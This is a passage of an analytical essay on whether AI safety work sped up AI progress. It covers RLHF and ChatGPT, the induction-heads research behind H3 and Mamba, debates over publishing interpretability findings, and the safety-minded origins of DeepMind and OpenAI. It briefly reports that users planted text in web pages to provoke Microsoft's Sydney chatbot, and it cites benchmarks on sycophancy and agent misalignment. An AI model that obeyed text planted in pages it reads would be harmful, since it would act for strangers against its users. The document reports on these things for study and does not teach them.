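Habryka then explained his $10 billion figure. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on how well particular products did. Product performance would therefore account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion was between 8% and 20% of that. He thought this was a reasonable share for the most successful AI product so far.

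Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting so much as AI investment. He said he would probably accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2 to 5%, on a total that large. He also corrected his own objection. When influences are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical sizes) add up. A hundred events could each move investment up or down by $10 billion and together produce a typical swing of only $100 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². ChatGPT could therefore have had a $10 billion effect even if many other causes had effects of similar size.

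Once they agreed on the dollar amount, they could compare the delay or acceleration in weeks. Christiano guessed how many weeks of acceleration a given increase in investment would cause, considering how fast investment was already growing and how much less each extra dollar achieves. Habryka thought each dollar of ChatGPT's $10 billion would do 3 to 5 times as much to bring AGI forward as the average dollar of AI investment, because a good part would go directly towards AGI.

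| What the estimate covers | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | a few days | no figure |
| A lasting 2–5% increase in investment | 1–2 weeks | 3–5 times as much per dollar |
| The same increase in a single year | under 1 week | no figure |
| The release of ChatGPT, all effects | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by Habryka's factor of 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's figure came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much more intense, and from his view that the extra money would attract still more. He also worried that, with Microsoft and Google both investing heavily, more large companies would be in the race and regulation might become harder. Neither estimate measures these effects well.

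The total of $200 billion to $500 billion was the weakest number in the exchange, and Habryka was very uncertain about it. Another commenter calculated that if four large technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI in 2023, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, and guessed that $50 billion for all four combined was more likely. If the true total was $100 billion, ChatGPT's $10 billion was 10% of it, and Christiano's conversion would put ChatGPT's effect at four or five weeks instead of one or two.

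Christiano also discounted the harm because, he argued, if people hadn't seen what language models could do, investment would have risen later but more suddenly, undoing part of any delay. He preferred a gradual rise because he expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study. *What just happened?* objects that safety researchers used this argument to excuse speeding up almost every ingredient of AI, each time assuming that some other ingredient would limit progress later. The objection doesn't rule out that such a limit would cancel some of the acceleration, but it is a fair warning, since Christiano's argument needs a real limit elsewhere and he didn't show how much of the acceleration it would cancel.

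### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

The table mostly concerns ChatGPT. The safety team's effect is smaller, since OpenAI might have released a similar product without RLHF, or someone else might eventually have developed RLHF. Christiano thought a model trained only to imitate good dialogues would have caused nearly as much excitement. Habryka thought training by imitation was much more laborious and gave a company less control over what its chatbot said, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

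The 73% result from Ouyang and colleagues is the best evidence on this point because they changed the training method and kept the underlying model the same. It slightly favours Habryka's view. But contractors judged ordinary prompts one at a time, and we can't infer from a preference of about three to one how many fewer people would have used the product without the new training method.

Participants in the discussion also compared two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that people rated highest, and text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, with full RLHF. One commenter who used these models most days saw a great improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and noticed on the day ChatGPT came out that it was better.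 These are a few people's impressions, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. OpenAI had also used human ratings to train 002, so the comparison is weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had worked on human feedback.

Average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. A commenter guessed that RLHF improved good answers only modestly but did more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how well they can prevent bad answers. If so, two models could get almost the same test score even if only one was fit to release.

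In early 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile and bizarre answers. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, so it seemed to offer a natural experiment in doing without the method. Habryka concluded that if Branwen was right, the next best method gave an "economically unviable" product, and he predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

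Sydney is weak evidence that chatbots need RLHF. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. It also read web pages, where some users planted text to provoke it, which nobody could do to ChatGPT. One commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, Google's chatbot from early 2022, did not, even though neither used RLHF. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he doubted it and offered to bet. Three years later, *What just happened?* states as fact that Microsoft didn't use RLHF for Sydney. It also says that the large GPT-3 compared with the 1.3-billion-parameter model had supervised training, which contradicts Ouyang and colleagues. Both slips make RLHF look more necessary than the evidence shows.

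The chat interface is a simpler explanation for ChatGPT's success. Anyone could use it for free and without technical knowledge, while earlier models were mainly for developers. Developers had access to instruction-following models for most of 2022, but those models never attracted a comparable public. This supports Christiano fairly well, because the public was evidently missing a great deal that already existed. But it doesn't show that a free chatbot without RLHF would have done equally well. A company might have been too afraid of embarrassing answers to offer one, and Google's decision to keep LaMDA from the general public is consistent with that.

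### Whether somebody else would have built it

Christiano thought others would soon have developed RLHF if his team had not. He pointed to Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have left RLHF alone if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this, because Schulman wanted to make useful things. Outsiders can learn little from this disagreement about one man's character. Habryka said Christiano's argument would persuade him more if companies unconnected to Christiano's team had built RLHF systems.

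DeepMind had built such a chatbot, Sparrow, but Irving led that work after moving there from OpenAI. In a remark quoted in *What just happened?*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he had thought the method wouldn't work because it "seemed too easy". After it did work, he concluded that a real chatbot needed RLHF. This is the strongest evidence for Habryka's view, because Hassabis doubted the method even though he ran one of the best-funded AI companies in the world and had good reason to want a chatbot.

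This fits the "right early" reply to the share-of-effort argument, that a small group will sometimes act on an idea that larger organisations know about and ignore. But the idea of training with human feedback was public, and several researchers elsewhere were already trying it on small problems. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier work, some of it from 2016 to 2019, that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and story writing. The safety researchers were unusually early in applying it to large language models and in continuing when the first attempts disappointed them. A competitor could have caught up within a year or two once it saw a commercial reason to, though nobody can say when it would have seen one.

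The critical history raises a good objection to this kind of reasoning. Many of the people who might have built RLHF instead were themselves safety researchers, who justified their own work on the grounds that somebody else would do it anyway. Each could be right about himself and the group still be wrong, because if five researchers are ready to do the same work, removing one changes almost nothing, but removing all five might delay it by years. Christiano's few days measure only what one person added, not what would have happened if everybody who worried about AI had stayed out of language models.

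### How the estimates have aged

AI investment is now much larger than the sums either man was discussing. *What just happened?* cites estimates that it accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on capital investment than the whole world spends on producing oil and gas. The paper calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the events that have most accelerated AI. Habryka had raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% within weeks, after analysts reported that it had gained 100 million monthly users in two months. If ChatGPT caused even a small part of the later boom, $10 billion was too low an estimate.

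That doesn't make the figure of 8 to 16 weeks right. When an industry grows quickly, a small change in timing involves a lot of money. If investment grows by 70% a year, making all of it 30 days earlier raises each later year's total by about 4.5%, or about $22 billion on a total of $500 billion. Early in the debate, Christiano suggested asking how many dollars were moved forward in time and by how much, and the boom has made this the better question.

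Christiano expected that, even without ChatGPT, people would have noticed what language models could do by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought public attention forward by at most 15 weeks. It would have brought advanced AI forward by less, because OpenAI, Anthropic and others were already building larger models during those weeks. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks is above this limit, and even his lower figure of 8 would require each week of earlier attention to bring advanced AI forward by more than half a week. The limit is rough, and it fails if, without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have had a much quieter reception as a tool for developers or Google and Microsoft would have raced less fiercely. Habryka was right about the dollars, but Christiano's estimate in weeks still looks somewhat more plausible.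 No later observation has tested either estimate directly.

Human feedback has become a smaller part of how companies train models. Anthropic replaced much of it with feedback from AI models in a method it called Constitutional AI. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives a timeline from ChatGPT in 2022 to reasoning models in 2024 and agents in 2025. Companies now train such models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. This supports Christiano's view that other methods could do much of what RLHF did. But RLHF also gave companies years of practice in applying reinforcement learning to language models, which may have helped them develop its successors. It is unknown how much sooner the successors came because of that practice.

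The safety team was responsible for only part of ChatGPT's effect. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. If half is right, and there was an even chance that others would have had an equally good method ready by late 2022, the team accounts for a quarter of the effect in expectation. That is two to four weeks on Habryka's estimate of the release's effect and between two days and a week on Christiano's. Both assumptions are guesses, and Christiano would give RLHF less than half. The result is well above zero for a team of that size, but much less than the years that some people have in mind when they say that safety research started the race.

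These figures leave out the possibility that safety researchers helped to bring about the large models themselves. In the comments on his post, Christiano said that there was a stronger case for harm from safety-motivated people helping to train language models at all than from their work on RLHF. They did so partly because RLHF needed capable models to work on. *What just happened?* quotes Irving's recollection that the team struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. According to the same history, Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI. Nobody in the 2023 debate estimated by how many weeks this work sped up AI, although it could easily have mattered more than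 RLHF, since ChatGPT depended on GPT-3 and its successors.

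## Interpretability research and new model architectures

The team that developed RLHF worked inside OpenAI and wanted the company to use its method. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal computations of neural networks, usually aren't trying to make models more capable, but some people in the field fear that their findings will help others do so. One example came in December 2022, when academics, mostly at Stanford, introduced a new kind of language model that they had designed using a result Anthropic researchers had published nine months earlier. Both groups described their work in detail, so we can follow the idea from one paper to the next and judge how much it mattered.

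### Induction heads

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers produce the next word:

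1. The first head copies information about each token into the token after it, so the model's internal record for "sat" now includes the fact that "cat" came before.
2. At the second "cat", the other head, called the induction head, finds the token that followed "cat" last time, which is "sat".
3. The induction head then makes "sat" more likely as the next token.

Repeating these steps gives "on the mat". For any tokens A and B, if B followed A earlier, the head predicts B when A appears again. This works even on random sequences, so the model can't simply be recalling phrases from its training.

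Olsson and colleagues hoped that understanding such mechanisms would help people find and fix safety problems. They proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. They studied 34 transformers and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In-context learning improved suddenly early in training, as the induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Switching off the heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, which was causal evidence, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. The researchers called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

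A later experiment supports them on one kind of task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads in three models and tested the models on artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off an equal number of other heads made little difference.

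### The tests behind H3

A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, called the state, which has a fixed size. If u_i is the input at step i, x_i the state and y_i the output, then

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i
y_i = C x_i + D u_i.

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D in a state space model. Computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. But in 2022 these models were worse than transformers at predicting language, and it was unclear whether their design was at fault or whether companies had put far more work into transformers.

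In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause with two small tests. In the induction-head test, a special marker appears in a string of symbols and again at the end, and the model must recall the symbol that followed it the first time. In the associative-recall test, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces are older state-space models, and H3 is the paper's new design.

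| Test | Guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5.0% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25.0% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens in different parts of the text. They designed H3 to do both. It computes three signals from the input, Q, K and V, and combines them as

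Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. SSM_shift is a state-space model that holds the most recent tokens, and SSM_diag is one that can hold information for the rest of the text. In the recall example, SSM_shift still holds "a" when "2" arrives. The inner multiplication therefore lets "2" through to SSM_diag, which stores it. When "a" appears again at the end, the outer multiplication releases the stored "2".

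The researchers then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The hybrids in the table keep two attention layers and use state-space layers for the rest.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
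| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces hybrid | 19.8 |
| H3 hybrid | 19.6 |

H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer, and the induction-head test helped the researchers find this large improvement. But the hybrids did better still, and the new layer hardly mattered in them. An older state-space model with two attention layers came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid, probably because attention can already do the recall that H3 was built to provide.

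Fu and colleagues scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters. On a standard collection of text, it had slightly lower perplexity than a transformer of the same size, 5.4 against 5.7. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. On a set of language tasks, a small version of H3 without attention averaged 40.4%, against 50.8% for a comparable transformer and 53.9% for the hybrid. The paper's other main contribution, a faster way to run state-space models on existing chips, was unrelated to induction heads.

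### Mamba and later hybrids

A year later Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, simplified the H3 design and changed how the state works. Earlier state-space models used the same matrices for every token, so they couldn't decide what to remember. In Mamba, some of these numbers depend on the token. In the simplest case, with x_t as the input and h_t as the state, the rule is

g_t = σ(w x_t + b)
h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t.

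Here w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If g_t is close to 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its memory, as it should for a filler such as "um". If g_t is close to 1, the model replaces its memory with the new token.

Gu and Dao used the induction-head test again. They trained Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens, and it still solved the task perfectly on sequences of about a million, while no other method they tried worked beyond twice the training length. They also tested selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens and skip the irrelevant ones scattered between them. Making the state depend on the input raised accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%. The H3 design with its original kind of state reached only 57.0%, and Gu and Dao argued that multiplications like H3's were not enough to solve such tasks.

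The largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 63.3% on a group of standard language tests. Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, averaged 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% with 6.9 billion parameters. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size. These results were impressive for a model of its size, but it was far smaller than the frontier models of the time.

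Companies have since used architectures derived from Mamba in products. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both first released in late 2025, combine many Mamba-type layers with a few attention layers, mainly to process long texts with fewer computing resources. Neither was among the most capable models when it came out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether those use anything similar.

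### How much the interpretability result contributed

Fu and colleagues wrote that Olsson and colleagues had inspired their tests. But Fu's group credited associative recall to a 2016 paper and described their layer as "loosely inspired by linear attention", an older approximation of attention that needs less compute. Gu and Dao had been working on memory for state-space models since at least 2020. Even without the interpretability paper, these researchers would have had the same goal, most of the same mathematics and a recall test.

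They might have taken longer to see the problem, though. The older state-space models scored 78% and 86% on associative recall, which looks like a modest weakness, but one of them barely beat guessing on the induction-head test. The scores aren't quite comparable, because the induction-head test used longer sequences and more symbols, but the new test made the failure much easier to see.

Interpretability research contributed less to Mamba. The selective copying task came from older memory tests, and the rule for updating the state is closely related to the gates that control memory in recurrent neural networks, a much older design. Gu and Dao noted that earlier work, including a 2020 paper of their own, had tried special cases of input-dependent memory. The main obstacle was slow computation, which they overcame by keeping the state in the chip's fastest memory and using known techniques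 for parallel computation. The induction-head result gave them a useful test and an argument for its importance.

A reasonable guess is that the interpretability paper brought this family of models forward by a few months. Its effect on when the most capable models arrive is probably far smaller and may be zero, since nobody has shown that those models depend on H3 or Mamba. The effect could grow if processing long texts with less compute becomes important enough for frontier companies to switch. But other researchers were also looking for alternatives to attention that need less compute, and they might have found one that worked.

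### The debate on publishing

Safety researchers began arguing about H3 soon after it appeared. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post, called it a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. The post also pointed to Hyena, a successor to H3 whose designers thanked interpretability researchers for inspiration. It said that neither paper was likely to shorten timelines much and that such designs probably wouldn't become the state of the art. But the papers showed that understanding models could help people improve them, which the post treated as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. It also described the downsides of secrecy as "really high" and reached no conclusion about whether publishing was worth the risk.

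Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, replied that H3 should hardly change anyone's mind. Other people had credited interpretability for advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that clever structure tends to do worse than methods that use more computing power. Chan didn't conclude that it was safe to publish everything. Few ideas for improving models last, so each harmless case is little evidence that publishing is safe, and a single idea that did last could have a very large effect.

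Alarm about H3 had already led Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher, to publish recommendations in April 2023. They suggested showing findings with high potential to advance capabilities to a small trusted group first, and publishing the rest widely. They expected a few decisions to account for most of the harm or benefit, so five harmless minor publications would not show that a major one was safe. They also thought the field might have produced few capability gains only because its tools were still poor, and that better tools would probably help with both safety and capabilities.

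Nate Soares made a similar argument in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. As MIRI's leader he had kept most of its research private, but his position here was milder. He guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would hinder the field's growth, which he wanted. If the field succeeded, he expected researchers to find serious capability improvements before they could make AI safe, and he thought they would have to stop publishing before they found them. He proposed a network of researchers from different organisations who would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance the frontier. He also thought it was much more urgent to stop people from publishing direct capabilities research.

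One commenter on Soares's post thought he underestimated the harm of secrecy by treating interpretability as a search for one big insight. The commenter argued that useful software improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things, and that interpretability tools would have to improve the same way. Given the choice, the commenter would rather have capabilities six months further ahead after five years, with everyone able to look inside their models easily, than have neither the tools nor the acceleration. The commenter therefore favoured publication even if it brought capabilities forward by about 180 days, far more than the H3 case suggests.

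Others questioned whether there was any effect worth trading off. One participant said that the track record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" and asked for one example of a substantial advance that interpretability had decisively influenced. Another suggested Hyena, if it worked as well as claimed in its paper. In a related discussion, someone guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%, or more than a month per year. The other person thought caution about interpretability made little difference, because improving models is hard and many people are already trying.

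Mamba's later history is some evidence against the claim of no lasting effect, because companies now sell models that descend partly from H3. It also supports Chan's doubts about the frontier, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. This may change. One commenter had heard the argument that as models grow, random changes become too expensive to try, so companies will have more reason to look to interpretability for ideas.

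Participants also disagreed about whether safety or capabilities gains more from a shared insight. One argued that capabilities researchers will usually make more of any new finding because there are more of them and their problems are easier. Another answered that this doesn't follow, again because of replaceability. If there are already many ways to improve a model, one more may add nothing, whereas a workable approach to an unsolved safety problem may be extremely valuable.

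### Correlations between safety and capability scores

The debate relied mostly on anecdotes, but researchers have tried to measure how safety and capabilities are related. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether models that do well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones. Many of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

They first gave each model a general capability score. Let B be a table in which each row is a model and each column a capability test, with the columns rescaled to have the same average and spread. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most. If PC₁ is that set of weights, then

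capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)_i.

This score captured about 71% of the variation across 26 chat models and 12 tests. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the correlation between capability tests averaged 67.5%. The table gives some of the results, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

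| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG attacks | resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
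| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked models' capabilities. A company can therefore train a larger model, score better on these tests and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Safety groups may also overestimate their own value if they take credit for better scores that larger models would soon have achieved anyway.

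These correlations don't show whether safety research speeds up capabilities. More training improves both a model's general ability and its TruthfulQA score, so the two would rise together even if safety researchers had never influenced capabilities. A low correlation doesn't prove that research is harmless either, since work on a safety problem unrelated to general ability could still produce an idea that somebody uses to build a better model. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of the study because it had no well-established tests.

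Later studies make it harder to summarise the relation between safety and capabilities in one number. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 tests and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models in similar ways, while safety tests with the same label often did not. The paper doesn't take this as proof that the safety tests were badly made, since a concept such as safety may have several parts. But it means the correlation between "safety" and capabilities depends heavily on which test someone picks.

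The measured link between capability and safety also depends on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines tests for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. For the first 21 models, the correlation between capability and results on misalignment tests was −0.45. With 19 more models it was −0.16, though this estimate was too uncertain to rule out a correlation as strong as the first. Among models from the same organisation, the correlations were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. Models with similar capability scores also had different safety scores, so general capability alone doesn't determine how a model does on these tests.

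To measure an externality directly, researchers would have to run an experiment, such as training two copies of a model, applying a safety method to only one, and comparing their capabilities. This would detect methods that improve the model itself, as RLHF made GPT-3 more useful. It would have missed the effect of the induction-head paper, because Olsson and colleagues explained how existing models worked without improving any of them. The gain in capabilities came later, when other people used the explanation to design a test.

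## The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither RLHF nor the work on induction heads seems to have brought advanced AI forward by more than about a month. There is a much stronger case that people who worried about AI had a large effect by helping to found the companies that now build it. In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

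Altman may have been teasing a prominent critic of his company, and he did not estimate the effect in months or years, but his claims are specific enough to check. If they are true, a group of fewer than a dozen people changed how the industry developed while trying to make it safer.

### Thiel's investment in DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis was a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. Hassabis ran the company until August 2026, when Google announced that he was handing over day-to-day control, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

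Legg knew the people at the Singularity Institute, which was renamed MIRI in 2013. The institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with support from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Sebastian Mallaby had close access to Hassabis for his biography of him, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). According to *Book Review*, an essay about the biography in the newsletter Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with connecting them with Thiel, and adds that Yudkowsky had strongly influenced Thiel's early investments in AI.

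Hassabis made his pitch at a party at Thiel's house. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to a New York Times account cited by Business Insider.

Hassabis also told the Times that he had prepared for that meeting for a year. He had evidently already chosen Thiel as a target, and would probably have found another way to reach him if Yudkowsky had refused to help. The introduction itself may therefore have saved only weeks or months. It is harder to say what Thiel would have done if he had never met Yudkowsky, because he might not have cared about AGI. Few other investors cared about it. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) summarises an interview in which Mallaby said that Luke Nosek, a partner at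 Thiel's investment firm, argued for the deal when most people thought AI was a dead end.

By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same biography. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012, but that autumn a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. By December Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding against DeepMind for the three people who built it. If DeepMind's founders had failed to raise money in 2010 and kept trying, they could probably have raised it by 2013. If so, Thiel's money gave the company a head start of at most two or three years.

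Some of the other possible investors also came from Yudkowsky's circle. LittleSis, a database of connections between influential people, lists Elon Musk, the technology investor Scott Banister, Horizons Ventures and Jaan Tallinn among DeepMind's owners. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky. He has said his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Horizons, the investment firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, had no obvious connection to the Singularity Institute, so not all of DeepMind's early money depended on people who shared the institute's views.

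Delaying DeepMind by two or three years would have delayed AI as a whole by much less. Google had started its own deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer in 2017. The chips that made large networks practical came from the video game market. DeepMind produced famous results in game playing, but as the LessWrong reviewer notes, it underestimated the benefits of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. It was therefore not in the lead when language models began to improve quickly. Its largest effect on the timing of AI may have been indirect, because its sale to Google in 2014 alarmed the people who later founded OpenAI.

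### The decision to start OpenAI

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom drew heavily on Yudkowsky's work and argued that a machine much cleverer than people could end human history if its goals were even slightly wrong. Musk recommended the book that August and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had read on the subject and recommended it. He thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, and Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts of the post.

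Three months later Altman proposed the project to Musk in an email that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk already feared Google. He had invested in DeepMind after Hassabis told him about the dangers of AI in 2012, and then watched Google buy the company. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Larry Page, Google's chief executive, looked forward to people merging with intelligent machines and called Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans. OpenAI launched that December.

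These records support Altman's claim quite well. The two men who did most to raise the money had both read Bostrom, adopted his view of the stakes, and gave that view as their reason. It's less clear that Yudkowsky himself was essential. Musk had heard the same warning from Hassabis, and Altman had studied AI as a student. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had their own reasons for wanting to work on AGI. Sutskever was one of the three Toronto researchers Google had hired after the auction, and without OpenAI he would presumably have stayed at Google Brain, with far more computing power.

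Safety-minded donors also helped fund OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in donations, but it was small compared with the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019. Karnofsky mainly wanted influence over how OpenAI handled risk. OpenAI could probably have continued without the grant, though it would have had less money while it was learning to train language models.

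Even if nobody had warned Musk and Altman, somebody would eventually have funded a rival to Google's AI work, because deep learning's commercial promise was clear by 2015. But Facebook and Baidu already had rival labs with money and talented people, and neither had made AGI its central aim. They saw no reason to devote those resources to a distant goal that most experts considered silly. An ordinary commercial rival might have taken several more years to try what OpenAI tried in 2019 and 2020.

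Christiano thought people rarely change the world a great deal by accident. OpenAI's founding fits this claim, because Altman, Musk and their colleagues worked hard at it for years. The company's history at first looks like a counterexample because Yudkowsky accidentally contributed to it. He persuaded ambitious people that AGI was possible and enormously important, and they accepted this much more readily than his advice about what to do next. He didn't want anyone to start such a company, and later wrote that OpenAI's launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

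### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Most of OpenAI's later importance comes from its decision to make language models much larger. Alec Radford, who was not on the safety team, trained the first GPT model in 2018 using Google's transformer. Amodei led the safety team before becoming research director. He and several colleagues who shared his worries then built much larger versions of Radford's model. He co-authored the GPT-2 paper in 2019 and led the work on GPT-3 in 2020.

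Between the two, in January 2020, ten OpenAI researchers published measurements of how language models improve with size. The physicist Jared Kaplan was the first author, and Amodei was the last. If N is the number of parameters and L the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, they found that

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant, provided that the model has enough data and training. Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, so the loss falls by 16%. The improvement is modest, but it continued steadily across the whole range they tested. A company could therefore estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it. Five of the ten authors later worked at Anthropic.

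Researchers at Baidu had published similar curves in 2017, for translation, speech and images as well as language. Anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from them, but the OpenAI researchers acted on the curves because they already expected that scale might lead to AGI. This fits the "right early" reply to Christiano.

Other companies were building larger models too, though, which gives a rough way to estimate the head start.

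| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

The size of the largest language model grew about elevenfold in the year before GPT-3. At that rate, somebody would have reached 175 billion parameters by early 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did. That estimate of the delay may be too short, because Nvidia and Microsoft were partly responding to GPT-2 and each further step cost much more than the last. Even with GPT-3 as an example to copy, Huawei and the South Korean company Naver took about a year to announce models of similar size. Without it, competitors might have taken two years or more to decide to pay for one.

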